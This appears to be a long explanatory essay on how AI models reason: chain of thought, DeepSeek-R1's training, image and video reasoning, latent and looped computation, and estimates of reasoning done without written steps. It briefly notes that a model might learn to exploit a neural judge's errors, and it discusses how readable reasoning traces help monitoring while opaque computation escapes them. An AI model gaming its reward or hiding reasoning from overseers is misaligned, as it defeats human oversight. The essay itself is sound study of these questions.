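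Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model taking about n steps cannot recognize every context-free language (the kind with nested structure, like brackets and program code) unless these languages can be parsed in little more than n² time. The best known parsing method takes about n^ω time, where ω is the exponent for multiplying matrices. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's recent proof that ω is exactly 9/4. This method therefore cannot get down to n², though a different one might.

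One kind of transformer provably cannot solve the five-object puzzle in a single pass for lists of every length, and the proof does not rely on a conjecture. Li and colleagues proved that if a transformer stores its numbers with a constant number of bits, a single pass stays within AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. Mathematicians showed in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot tell whether a long list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Solving the puzzle would solve this problem too, because if A and B swap at every 1, they end up in each other's places only when the number of ones is odd. Real models do use a fixed number of bits, although Li and colleagues' proof also makes assumptions about how they round.

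If TC⁰ turned out to equal NC¹, some transformer of fixed depth might be able to solve the puzzle at any length without writing anything down. But the four-layer models from He and colleagues would still lose track after about 30 items.

### Connecting facts from different texts

Depth cannot be the whole explanation, because written steps also help with questions that take only two or three inferences. *Why Think Step by Step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) offers an explanation based on the training data. Most texts discuss closely related things. A model may have read many reports of rain raising a river, and many of high water closing a bridge, but none that mention both the rain and the bridge.

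Suppose that it rains on 30% of days. The river is high on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, and the bridge closes on 80% of days with high water and 10% of other days. The chance that the bridge closes when it rains is then

P(closed | rain) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

Suppose a model must predict whether a bridge is closed when it rains, but has never seen rain and the bridge together. If it answers directly, it has little information to use and may give the overall closure rate, which is 39% of days. If it first writes whether the river is high, it can use two relationships it knows well, between rain and the river and between the river and the bridge. It will write "high" nine times out of ten, and its predicted probability that the bridge is closed will average 73%.

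Prystawski and colleagues studied variables arranged in a chain, where the learner sees only neighbouring pairs during training. They proved that going through the variables in between gives a less biased estimate than guessing directly. They then trained transformers on artificial networks of yes-or-no variables, with each training example covering only a small neighbourhood. Estimates improved when the model first produced the values of relevant intermediate variables, but not when it produced irrelevant ones. Intermediate steps gave no advantage when the training examples did not follow the network's structure.

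This works only if the intermediate variable captures the whole connection. If rain also closed the bridge by causing landslides, a model that reasoned only about the river would be too confident that the bridge was open. Natural text is also much messier than these networks, so although the experiments show that local training data can make steps useful, they don't show how much of the benefit in real models comes from such data.

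The two explanations lead to different predictions. If a model needs steps because its training data never connected two facts, enough examples that do connect them should remove the need. If it needs them because it has too few layers, more examples will not help.

### From scratchpads to prompts

Models first learned to write out steps by copying people's. In *Show Your Work*, Nye and colleagues (2021) trained language models on examples that showed the working in a "scratchpad" before the answer. The tasks included long addition, evaluating polynomials and predicting line by line what a Python program would do. On polynomials, a model trained this way was 50.7% accurate, compared with 31.8% for a model trained to give the answer directly.

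Large models turned out not to need special training to write out their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues trace the discovery of chain of thought to a 2021 paper by Reynolds and McDonell and to 2022 papers by Wei's and Kojima's groups. Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. With these examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model solved 56.9% of a set of school word problems, up from 17.9%. Much smaller models gained nothing, because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical.

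Wei and colleagues also tried two controls. In one, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it would have needed, which gave it extra forward passes but no content. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Neither control did much better than having the model answer directly. The benefit therefore came from steps that had content and the model could read before it answered.

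Kojima and colleagues raised the accuracy of one of OpenAI's models on the same word problems from 10.4% to 40.7% without giving it any examples, by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The phrase probably makes the model continue in the style of the worked solutions it saw in training, since a sentence that short cannot teach it arithmetic.

Good worked solutions are expensive to write, so researchers began to let models write their own. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had a model write reasoning for many questions, kept only the reasoning that ended in the right answer, trained the model on it and repeated the process. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer as a hint and had it write reasoning that led there. This produced more training data, but some of it was reasoning towards an answer the model had already been given.

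### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but did not publish the training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. The simplest version, R1-Zero, learned without human examples of reasoning.

DeepSeek started with a model trained only to predict text and instructed it to put its reasoning between two markers, then give an answer. The questions were ones whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics problems with a single result and programming tasks with tests. The model made 16 separate attempts at each question. The program rewarded an attempt for a correct answer and for using the markers properly. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network as a judge, because the model might have learned to exploit the judge's errors.

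The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced a year earlier. It compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the five-object puzzle and one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong attempt has one of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes every token of the correct attempt more likely and every token of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

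| Correct attempts out of four | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none to penalize |

A rare success counts for more than a routine one. If the model always succeeds or always fails, all the advantages are zero and it learns nothing from the question, so training needs questions the model can solve only some of the time. Older methods trained a second large network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of computation.

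The algorithm also limits how far one update can change the model. Let ρ be the probability of some output under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The update aims to increase

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" keeps ρ within the given range. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, there is nothing more to gain once the output has become 20% more likely. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy.

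Over about 10,000 updates, R1-Zero's responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and its accuracy rose with them. It also began to check its work and backtrack. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became common only after about 8,000 updates. In one example, the model stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote that this was an "aha moment" and started to re-evaluate its steps.

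Nobody had told the model to check its work, but the advantage formula shows how a reward for correct answers can encourage checking. Suppose half the attempts at a question include a check and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half succeed only 40%. The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Attempts with a check then have an average advantage of (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.49 = 0.41, and the others have −0.41. Checking becomes more common because attempts that include it succeed more often.

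Longer responses are not always a sign of better reasoning, however. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the model DeepSeek started from already wrote "aha" passages before any reinforcement learning, so training only made them more frequent. They also found that GRPO, as DeepSeek first published it, is biased because it divides each attempt's effect by its length. With an advantage of −0.58, a wrong attempt of 100 tokens is penalized by 0.0058 per token, and one of 1,000 tokens by only 0.00058. This favors long wrong answers over short ones, and may explain some of the growth in the length of reasoning models' responses.

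R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the starting model on thousands of readable examples of long reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model produced about 600,000 examples of reasoning, which DeepSeek filtered and combined with 200,000 examples of other tasks for another round of training. A last stage of reinforcement learning added rewards for being helpful and harmless.

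### A grade for the answer, none for the thought

R1-Zero's main reward depends on the answer alone. Beyond the check on the markers, nothing grades the thought. Suppose the five-object question asks only which object ends up in third place, and one attempt overlooks the first swap:

```
start                A B C D E
swap places 2, 4     A D C B E
swap places 3, 5     A D E B C
swap places 1, 4     B D E A C
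swap places 2, 3     B E D A C
swap places 4, 5     B E D C A
```

Every line after the start is wrong, but the third object is still D. The attempt earns the same reward as one with no mistakes, and training makes all its tokens more likely, including the wrong lines. Another attempt might get five lines right and the sixth wrong, and training would make all its tokens less likely. Over many questions, overlooking a swap will usually lead to a wrong answer, so training discourages it on average. But training discourages bad reasoning only to the extent that bad reasoning leads to wrong answers. Rewarding individual steps is one response to this problem, but it has its own difficulties.

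A model's written thought can matter a great deal even when it isn't graded. He et al. used GRPO and two similar algorithms to train small transformers that already wrote out their steps, rewarding only the final answer. The models then got 71% to 80% of lists of 32 rearrangements right. Replacing the written steps with filler reduced accuracy to chance, as erasing them had done in models trained without reinforcement learning.

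Korbak and colleagues compare such a chain of thought to the hidden state. Training shapes both through their contribution to the answer, without supervising either directly. This helps anyone reading the text, because training does not reward the model for making its reasoning look good. The model may write down an intention that would be penalized in its answer. But the reward does not keep the text readable either, as R1-Zero's mixed languages showed.

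In practice, the separation is incomplete. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give agreeable answers can also change how it reasons. DeepSeek's later training stages graded some properties of R1's reasoning directly. One reward favored keeping the chain of thought in one language, and the check for harmful content covered the reasoning as well as the answer. Neither reward depended on whether the steps were correct.

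## Thought in images

Text can easily hold the order of five objects or a partial product, but shapes are harder to put into words. *Imagery and Imagination*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of turning a capital D on its back and putting it on top of a J. Most people picture the letters and then notice an umbrella. Some AI systems now draw pictures before they answer, which could help them in the same way.

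### What makes a picture a thought

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about what people have in their heads when they picture an umbrella. Stephen Kosslyn held that a mental image is like a picture, with its parts arranged like the parts of the thing it shows. Zenon Pylyshyn held that it is a set of descriptions, such as "the curve is above the hook". Much of the argument concerned experiments in which people memorized a map and then shifted their attention from one place to another. They took longer when the places were far apart. Kosslyn concluded that the image has distances to cross. Pylyshyn replied that people know longer journeys take longer, so they take more time when they imagine one.

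The picture theory does not require a little viewer inside the head. *Imagery, Mental* explains that Kosslyn defined scanning, panning and zooming as operations that a digital computer could perform.

Part of this dispute disappears with a machine, because anyone can open the image file and see a grid of pixels. But a model converts the pixels into lists of numbers before using them, and may lose their arrangement in the process. A picture in the output may play no part in the model's reasoning. It works as a thought if the model gets something from the arrangement that it had not already put into words, like the umbrella, and can use it in a later decision.

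### One folded sheet, two ways

*Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works through a paper-folding problem in words and in images. Someone folds the right third of a square sheet over the middle third, then folds both layers over the left third. They then cut two triangles through all three layers, one pointing right and, below it, one pointing left. The task is to find how many triangles point left when the sheet is unfolded.

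```
folded      one fold undone      open

.           . .                  . . .
>           > <                  > < >
<           < >                  < > <
```

The answer is three. To reach this answer in words, a model writes two tables after each unfolding. One records which squares contain paper and which have a hole, and the other names the shape of each hole. For every hole, the model also has to apply the rule that reflection across a vertical crease reverses a triangle's direction. Drawing the mirror image of the flap reverses everything on it at once, including shapes that have no name. The drawing also preserves the outline of the paper, which Wu and colleagues found hard to describe completely in text. For example, a diagonal fold cuts through the squares of the table.

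In another example from the paper, a model working in words reflected a right-pointing triangle across a horizontal crease and wrote that it now pointed down, when it should still have pointed right. A model trained to draw each stage produced correct drawings for the same problem, though some of its written commentary was wrong.

### How machines use pictures

The diagram above is made of ordinary characters, so a language model can write one for itself. Visualization-of-Thought, a 2024 prompting method, gets models to do this. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the results as simplified text proxies for images. The method is still a chain of thought, and the model reads the rows as one long sequence of tokens, so it has to work out where each row begins to find out which character is above another.

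Other systems use tools. With Visual Sketchpad, also from 2024, a model can write code that draws on an image, such as an extra line in a geometry figure, and then look at the result. *Reasoning via Video* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) credits OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini with introducing "thinking with images". These models can choose part of a picture, which a program crops or enlarges and returns as a new input. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) points out that the model does not generate this visual information. Cropping is therefore closer to looking again than to imagining, while drawing a line adds something new to the image. Li and colleagues doubt that gains from tools show a model reasoning in images at all.

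Li and colleagues' own method, Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought, has the model generate the pictures itself. Their model has a fixed vocabulary of image tokens, each standing for a small piece of a picture, and it produces them one at a time, just as it produces words. After each written step z it draws an image v, and the next written step depends on both:

```
image i       ~  P( v_i   | z_1, v_1, ..., z_i )
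next step     ~  P( z_i+1 | x, z_1, v_1, ..., z_i, v_i )
```

Ordinary training treats all wrong tokens as equally wrong, which suits pictures poorly because a slightly different shade of blue does no harm. Li and colleagues therefore added a penalty that multiplies the probability the model gives each token by that token's squared distance from the correct one. If the squared distance is 0.1 for a similar shade and 4 for part of the wrong object, giving each a 10% probability adds 0.01 and 0.4 to the penalty, respectively.

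Video models can solve a puzzle without written steps. Given a picture of a maze, they can produce a clip of a ball moving to the exit. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chain-of-frames", by analogy with chain of thought. The analogy is misleading for the usual kind of video model, which starts with noise and removes it from the whole clip over a series of steps, so frame 100 doesn't follow from frame 99 the way one line of working follows from the line above. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) found that the reasoning happens mainly along the noise-removal steps. Several routes through the maze appear at once in the early steps, and most fade later. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) found that the route is set within the first few steps and that later steps change only visual details. The two accounts differ on when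 the route is decided, but on both, the half-finished clip is a better candidate for a thought than the individual frames.

A video model can use a finished clip as a thought by continuing from its last frame, and *Video Models Reason Early* reports that models need such chains of clips for long mazes. But the model loses anything the last frame doesn't show. *Memento* (2026) found that chaining helped on a maze but not on tasks where the relevant state wasn't visible in the frame.

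### Do the pictures help?

Li and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model in several ways on three kinds of problem. Each problem had a picture of a grid and a list of moves, and the model had to say what happened. In the first kind, the moves led through a maze. In the second, an agent had to pick up a printer and install it, and in the third, the agent crossed a frozen lake with holes in it.

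| Task | Immediate answer | Written coordinates | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71.7% | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Printer | 72.5% | 98.1% | 95.1% |
| Frozen lake | 77.9% | 61.5% | 85.6% |

The text version did better on the two simpler tasks. On the lake task, about 91% of its mistakes came from recording the holes in the wrong positions. Its accuracy fell from 94% on a three-by-three grid to 39% on a six-by-six grid, while the version with images stayed above 83%. So the main problem was copying the picture into words, and the reasoning that followed may have been fine. *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) objects that mazes can be solved well enough without pictures, and the 97.9% result supports this.

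Wu and colleagues made a broader comparison with BAGEL, an open model that can generate both text and images. They trained it on seven tasks, using worked solutions that showed each intermediate state as an image, described it in text or left it out. Images gave the best results on folding paper, predicting an unseen side of a stack of cubes, following a bouncing ball and rearranging objects in a scene. But for the ball and the objects, images were compared only with solutions that left the states out, because Wu and colleagues considered precise coordinates too hard for the model to write. The paper-folding result is stronger, since the model needed more than four times as many training examples to do as well with text.

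Images brought no clear gain on mazes or on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. To find out why, the researchers trained a small network to read the current position in a maze from BAGEL's hidden states. The network succeeded almost every time, even though all coordinates were hidden in the solutions BAGEL was trained on. BAGEL was already tracking its position internally, so a picture could add little. On photographs of real rooms, images raised accuracy from 46.5% to 60.9% on questions about where an object was relative to the camera, but lowered it slightly in four of the six question categories.

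All these models had been trained on the tasks. *MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) mostly tested models as their developers had released them, on five kinds of visual puzzle that take one to five steps to solve. In Rush Hour, for example, the model has to clear a path for a red car to leave a car park. The cars stand at odd angles, which makes the scene awkward to describe in words. No kind of visual thinking reliably beat text. The image-generating version of Gemini 3 did no better than the text-only version, and video models never did better than chance. On the hardest level, every model scored at or below chance, while five PhD students, two of whom co-wrote the paper, solved more than 60% of the puzzles.

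The models could do the planning. When the researchers wrote out the position, size and angle of every car, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as the people had with pictures. Replacing the models' own drawings with correct ones helped a lot on a puzzle about fitting shapes together. On two folding puzzles, it only brought the image-generating models up to the level of their text-only counterparts, and on the remaining tasks they still did not reliably beat chance. The models therefore drew incorrectly and also often failed to use a correct drawing.

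Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, found that one kind of picture did help, a copy of the puzzle with a grid and coordinates added. Google's Nano Banana 2 solved 35% of easy mazes with written reasoning and 55% when it first drew this copy. It solved only 10% when it drew a new picture after every move, probably because errors accumulated from one picture to the next. The easy set seems to contain just 20 mazes, so the model solved only four more with the grid, but the grid also raised its score on all five other puzzles. The grid probably helps by making positions easy to put into words, in which case the picture supports written reasoning instead of replacing it.

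Some earlier gains from step-by-step pictures came from a flaw in the test. The procedure gave models the number of moves in the shortest solution, which narrowed down the possible answers. Using such pictures, the open model Show-o2 scored 56.6% on a parking puzzle with this hint and zero after Zhu and colleagues removed it.

They conclude that models have more trouble understanding pictures than drawing them, since most open models did no better with perfect pictures than with their own. But many of those models scored zero either way, so the comparison cannot show which problem came first. Drawing errors clearly mattered for Nano Banana 2, whose score on mazes rose from 55% to 85% when it was given a perfect grid.

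Results for video models depend heavily on what counts as a solution. Wiedemer and colleagues report that Google's Veo 3 solved 78% of five-by-five mazes in at least one of ten attempts, though someone still has to pick out the successful attempt. Veo 2, released a few months earlier, solved 14%. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI's Sora-2 got a ball to the goal in 75% of regular mazes but took the shortest path in only 1.4%. In some models' clips, the ball went through walls, or disappeared and reappeared elsewhere. Training on solved mazes raised an open model's rate of perfect paths from zero to 33.3%.

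Generating pictures is also expensive. Zeller and colleagues paid $3.20 for each Veo 3.1 video, over 60,000 times the cost of an answer from the text-only Gemini 2.5, which performed about as well.

### Checking a picture against the truth

Puzzles make pictures easy to check because a program can calculate the true state after every move. Li and colleagues compared each generated picture with that state and counted how many were correct before the first mistake. If a model draws ten pictures and the seventh is the first wrong one, it scores six out of ten, even if the last three are right. On mazes, their model averaged 94.5%. They also found changes where nothing should have changed in about 10% of cases. When they trained the model without the distance penalty, its average fell to 69.3% and the accuracy of its final answers fell from 93.0% to 74.7%. They could not run this check on the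 frozen lake task, where pictures helped most, because its pictures were too detailed.

Comparing pixels would be too strict, since two drawings can differ in style and show the same state. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (2026) gives a judging model the true image and tells it to ignore style but score zero if any object, relation or marking that matters to the task differs. Wu and colleagues compared only the shapes in their model's views of stacked cubes. More than half of the drawn views were correct, but almost none of the views written as tables of characters were. A language model judged the drawings, while a program checked the tables for exact matches, so the stricter check may explain some of this difference. For videos of a ball in a maze, Wan and colleagues track the ball through every frame and separately measure whether the maze has changed.

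A correct picture may still have no effect on the answer. One way to find out is to swap it for another. Zhu and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-Plus, which solved 70% of easy mazes using text alone:

| Picture supplied with the maze | Mazes solved |
|---|---|
| Correct grid | 100% |
| Random noise | 60% |
| Picture from a different maze | 15% |

The model evidently used what the pictures showed, since a plausible but wrong picture did far more damage than noise. This also means a model's own bad drawings can mislead it.

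Models don't reliably catch such mistakes. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) planted false statements about an image in the reasoning of ten models. Even on questions a model had previously answered with more than 99% confidence, it recovered only 47.5% of the time on average. A model could therefore draw the right picture, describe it wrongly and continue reasoning from that description.

Outside puzzles, there is often no true state to compare a model's sketch with. If a model sketches the layout of a kitchen before painting it, many different sketches would be acceptable. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) calls checking such sketches "largely unsolved", because a sketch can only be compared with the finished image, and by then it is hard to tell whether a fault came from the sketch or the painting.

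## Thought in abstract internal states

People can check a drawn maze or a written sum because they already know what drawings and words stand for. A system can also think in lists of numbers whose meaning comes only from how the system learned to use them. Game-playing agents planned this way before language models wrote chains of thought, and some recent language models also reason partly this way.

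### Planning in a learned state

A conventional chess program can search ahead because its programmers gave it the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans without being told how the game works. It learns three functions instead:

```
h:  the observations so far              →  state s0
g:  state s(k−1) and an imagined move    →  state s(k), predicted reward
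f:  any state s(k)                       →  promising moves, value of the state
```

MuZero uses a learned function, h, to turn the board or screen into a hidden state, and another, g, to predict the hidden states that would follow from various moves. In board games, it adds 800 predicted states to its search tree before each move. Suppose that in a video game, jumping earns 1 point immediately and leads to a state with a value of 2, while waiting earns nothing and leads to a state with a value of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, jumping is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the agent waits.

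In the chess program, a programmer defined each branch to stand for a position. MuZero's states get their content from training, which pushes them to predict only rewards, values and good moves. A state can therefore leave out the colour of the background, and the agent can learn internal rules that differ from the game's if they make its plans more accurate. Researchers can check whether a state predicts the right reward, but there is no correct state to compare it with.

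Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues began publishing in 2019, also learns a model of its environment and imagines sequences of states. But it does so during training, to improve its policy. When it acts, it picks an action from its current state without looking ahead. The imagined sequences affect later decisions only by changing its parameters, so they resemble practice more than deliberation. Dreamer's states are easier to inspect than MuZero's because it also learns to turn them back into pictures.

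### A hidden state in place of a sentence

At the end of each pass, a language model reduces its last hidden state to one token, and only that token goes back to the first layer. With QwQ-32B's vocabulary of 151,643 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 151,643). The hidden state consists of 5,120 numbers, which take up 81,920 bits at 16 bits each, although the model probably uses only a small part of that capacity.

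Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", skips this step. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) describes how the model switches between two modes. It writes tokens as usual in language mode, while in latent mode it feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, without choosing a word. Each list of numbers it feeds back is a continuous thought, a kind of latent thought.

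Nobody can write example thoughts of this kind for a model to copy, so the researchers began with written reasoning and removed it one step at a time. For 62 × 79, with one continuous thought per removed step, training would look like this:

```
stage 0   9 × 62 = 558   70 × 62 = 4340   558 + 4340 = 4898   answer 4898
stage 1   [h1]           70 × 62 = 4340   558 + 4340 = 4898   answer 4898
stage 2   [h1]           [h2]             558 + 4340 = 4898   answer 4898
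stage 3   [h1]           [h2]             [h3]                answer 4898
```

At each stage, training makes the remaining text more likely. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the quantity to reduce at stage k, for a solution with M steps, as

−log P(steps k+1 to M | question, latent state h_k)

This only requires the thoughts to help the model write what comes next, so h1 doesn't have to stand for 558. At stage 2 the model has to write "558 + 4340", so it must have worked out both products somewhere in its hidden states. At stage 3 it only has to write the answer, and a rough estimate combined with the last digit might work almost as well as the exact products. The content of a continuous thought can therefore change during training, even if its position stays the same.

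The researchers tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. On school mathematics problems, it got 34.1% right with continuous thoughts, 42.9% with written steps, and 16.5% when it answered immediately. On logic puzzles with many dead ends, it got 97.0% right with continuous thoughts and 77.5% with written steps. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* offers a reason for such a difference between tasks. Choosing a token commits the model to one path, which helps it calculate precisely but makes an early mistake more damaging. A continuous thought can keep several paths open.

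The puzzle result is weaker evidence for continuous thoughts than it looks. A model whose written steps were gradually removed and not replaced got 98.2% of the puzzles right, so much of the gain may come from the gradual removal of the text.

Continuous thoughts are also slow to train. The model can process reasoning text that already exists in parallel, but it has to compute each continuous thought before it can start the next, so training has to go through them in order. This may be one reason written reasoning has remained the standard.

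The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026, combines both approaches. According to the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka, it writes tokens normally but also mixes the previous token's last hidden state into the next input. With this design, a model with a billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but its reasoning was no longer shorter once it had also been trained to follow instructions.

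### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth keeps the extra computation within a single token. The model sends the hidden state through the same layers more than once before it writes anything. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018, and models built this way are also called looped transformers. In the version that *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) tested, x is the list of numbers for the input tokens, z is the state carried from loop to loop, and F is a stack of four layers:

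z₀ = 0, and then z_(t+1) = F(x + z_t)

Adding x on each loop gives the layers continued access to the original input. After 12 loops, the model has applied 48 layers but stores parameters for only four.

Larger models use fewer loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues described a 3.5-billion-parameter model that loops only its four middle layers; the two layers before them and the two after run once. Whoever runs the model chooses the number of loops.

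| Model | Layers stored | Layers applied per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 22 × 2 = 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 48 × 4 = 192 |
| Geiping and colleagues, 8 loops | 8 | 2 + 4 × 8 + 2 = 36 |
| Geiping and colleagues, 64 loops | 8 | 2 + 4 × 64 + 2 = 260 |

Raschka points out that looping saves less than one would expect from these numbers. Nanbeige4.2-3B needs about half as much memory for its layers' parameters as a model with 44 separate layers, but it does about as much computing. For each loop, it also has to store a separate set of results for later tokens to look up. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one set between the loops, which halved this storage but made the model worse. A third loop improved performance only slightly and made training slower and less stable. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) also reports that a model trained with loops from the start did much better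 than an ordinary model converted to loops later.

The extra passes improve reasoning more than knowledge. In experiments from 2025 that Raschka summarises, looping hardly changed how much information a model could memorise, but it improved the model's answers to multi-step mathematics problems. Similarly, the score of Geiping and colleagues' model on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight loops, while its mathematics and programming improved with more. The earlier example of the list of swaps suggests why, since longer lists need more rounds of combining and each loop gives the model more layers in which to do them.

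In some designs, the model determines how many loops each token gets. In the Universal Transformer, a small trained function produces a halting probability after each loop, and the model stops when the sum of these probabilities passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.99 and probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, it would stop after the third loop. Geiping and colleagues' model can stop when another loop barely changes its prediction of the next token.

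This choice affects whether looping counts as thinking. Under Hanna and Corrado's definition, two fixed loops don't count as a thought any more than ordinary layers do, but a model that decides whether to loop again comes closer to choosing a thought action. DeepMind's definition is broader but still requires the state between loops to have content. Researchers would have to find that content in the numbers that make up the state, as Wu and colleagues did with BAGEL's position in a maze.

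Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* makes it possible to compare looping with continuous thoughts. Redwood, a non-profit that works on AI safety, adapts Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count of sequential steps so that it starts again wherever the computation passes through readable text. For a standard transformer this gives roughly

layers × (4 × log₂ of the hidden list's length + log₂ of the text's length + 17)

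with both logarithms rounded up. For a model of QwQ-32B's size and a text of 131,072 tokens, this is 64 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 5,504. Running all the layers twice would double it to 11,008. A hundred continuous thoughts in a row would multiply it by 100, to 550,400. A written chain of thought adds nothing to the count however long it gets, because every step passes through text.

### How much a model can do without writing

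A formula for depth gives a limit on sequential steps, but it does not measure how much a trained model accomplishes within them. The no-CoT time horizon attempts to measure this as the time a human needs for tasks that a model gets right half the time without writing any chain of thought. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 study, estimated it for models released since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, applied the same method to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

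They start with benchmarks whose questions have an estimated human completion time. In most of them the answer is a single token, so the model has to do all its work in one pass. They correct the scores for lucky guesses, give every benchmark equal weight, and fit a curve that can be written as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. For GPT-5.5 the horizon came to 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. The Think Fast researchers had expected horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade, which is roughly one doubling a year.

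GPT-6 Astra reached that range in September 2026. Its thinking cannot be switched off, so the researchers set its effort to low, told it to give the final answer as its first token, and confirmed that it had used no reasoning tokens. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 benchmarks, but some abilities improved much more than others.

| Benchmark, no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
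|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The researchers estimate that Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes using mathematics alone. The researchers' range and best guess both depend heavily on an assumption, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. Fitting a curve to find where success falls to half requires failures as well as successes, and the suite has too few long tasks for Astra to fail.

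The curve fitted to the real results from the 31 single-token benchmarks has a horizon of 2.5 hours and a steepness of only 0.276. It falls so slowly that it predicts Astra would solve 27% of tasks that take a person 96 hours, without writing out any reasoning, which is hard to believe. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with human times from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on each. This lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes, but the new curve still gives Astra a 26% chance of solving a two-hour task, where the researchers had assumed zero.

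One reader objected that nothing in the data supports those zeros. The researchers replied that the original curve is uninformative too, and that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so it would surely fail at much longer ones. They also showed how the estimate changes with the choice of imaginary benchmarks. Three at 32, 64 and 128 hours give a median of 60 minutes, and twenty that start at one hour give 13 minutes. Removing the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved, instead of adding imaginary ones, gave 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards Astra's best results. A horizon of at least about 8 minutes is reasonably well supported, but the upper end is mostly a guess until someone builds longer tasks.

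The human times are also estimates, and the researchers' intervals allow for errors in them. If all the times were double their true values, correcting them would halve every model's horizon but leave the ratio between GPT-5.5 and Astra unchanged. Errors that affect only some kinds of task would matter more. Astra's horizon is about 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle, and about 24 minutes on competition mathematics, so the overall figure depends a lot on which benchmarks the suite includes.

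Memorisation could also inflate the horizon. Many of the benchmarks are public, so a model may have seen the questions and answers during training and recall an answer instead of working it out. Randomly generated questions avoid this. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which models track four variables through a list of assignments. With b = 9 and d = 3, for example, "b = b − d" makes b equal to 6, and a later line may use the new value. Without writing anything, Astra managed about four times as many steps as the next best OpenAI model, but it could sometimes guess the result by statistical shortcuts. On versions designed to make those shortcuts harder, all the models did worse, but Astra still managed about three times as many steps as the others, a lead that memorised answers cannot explain.

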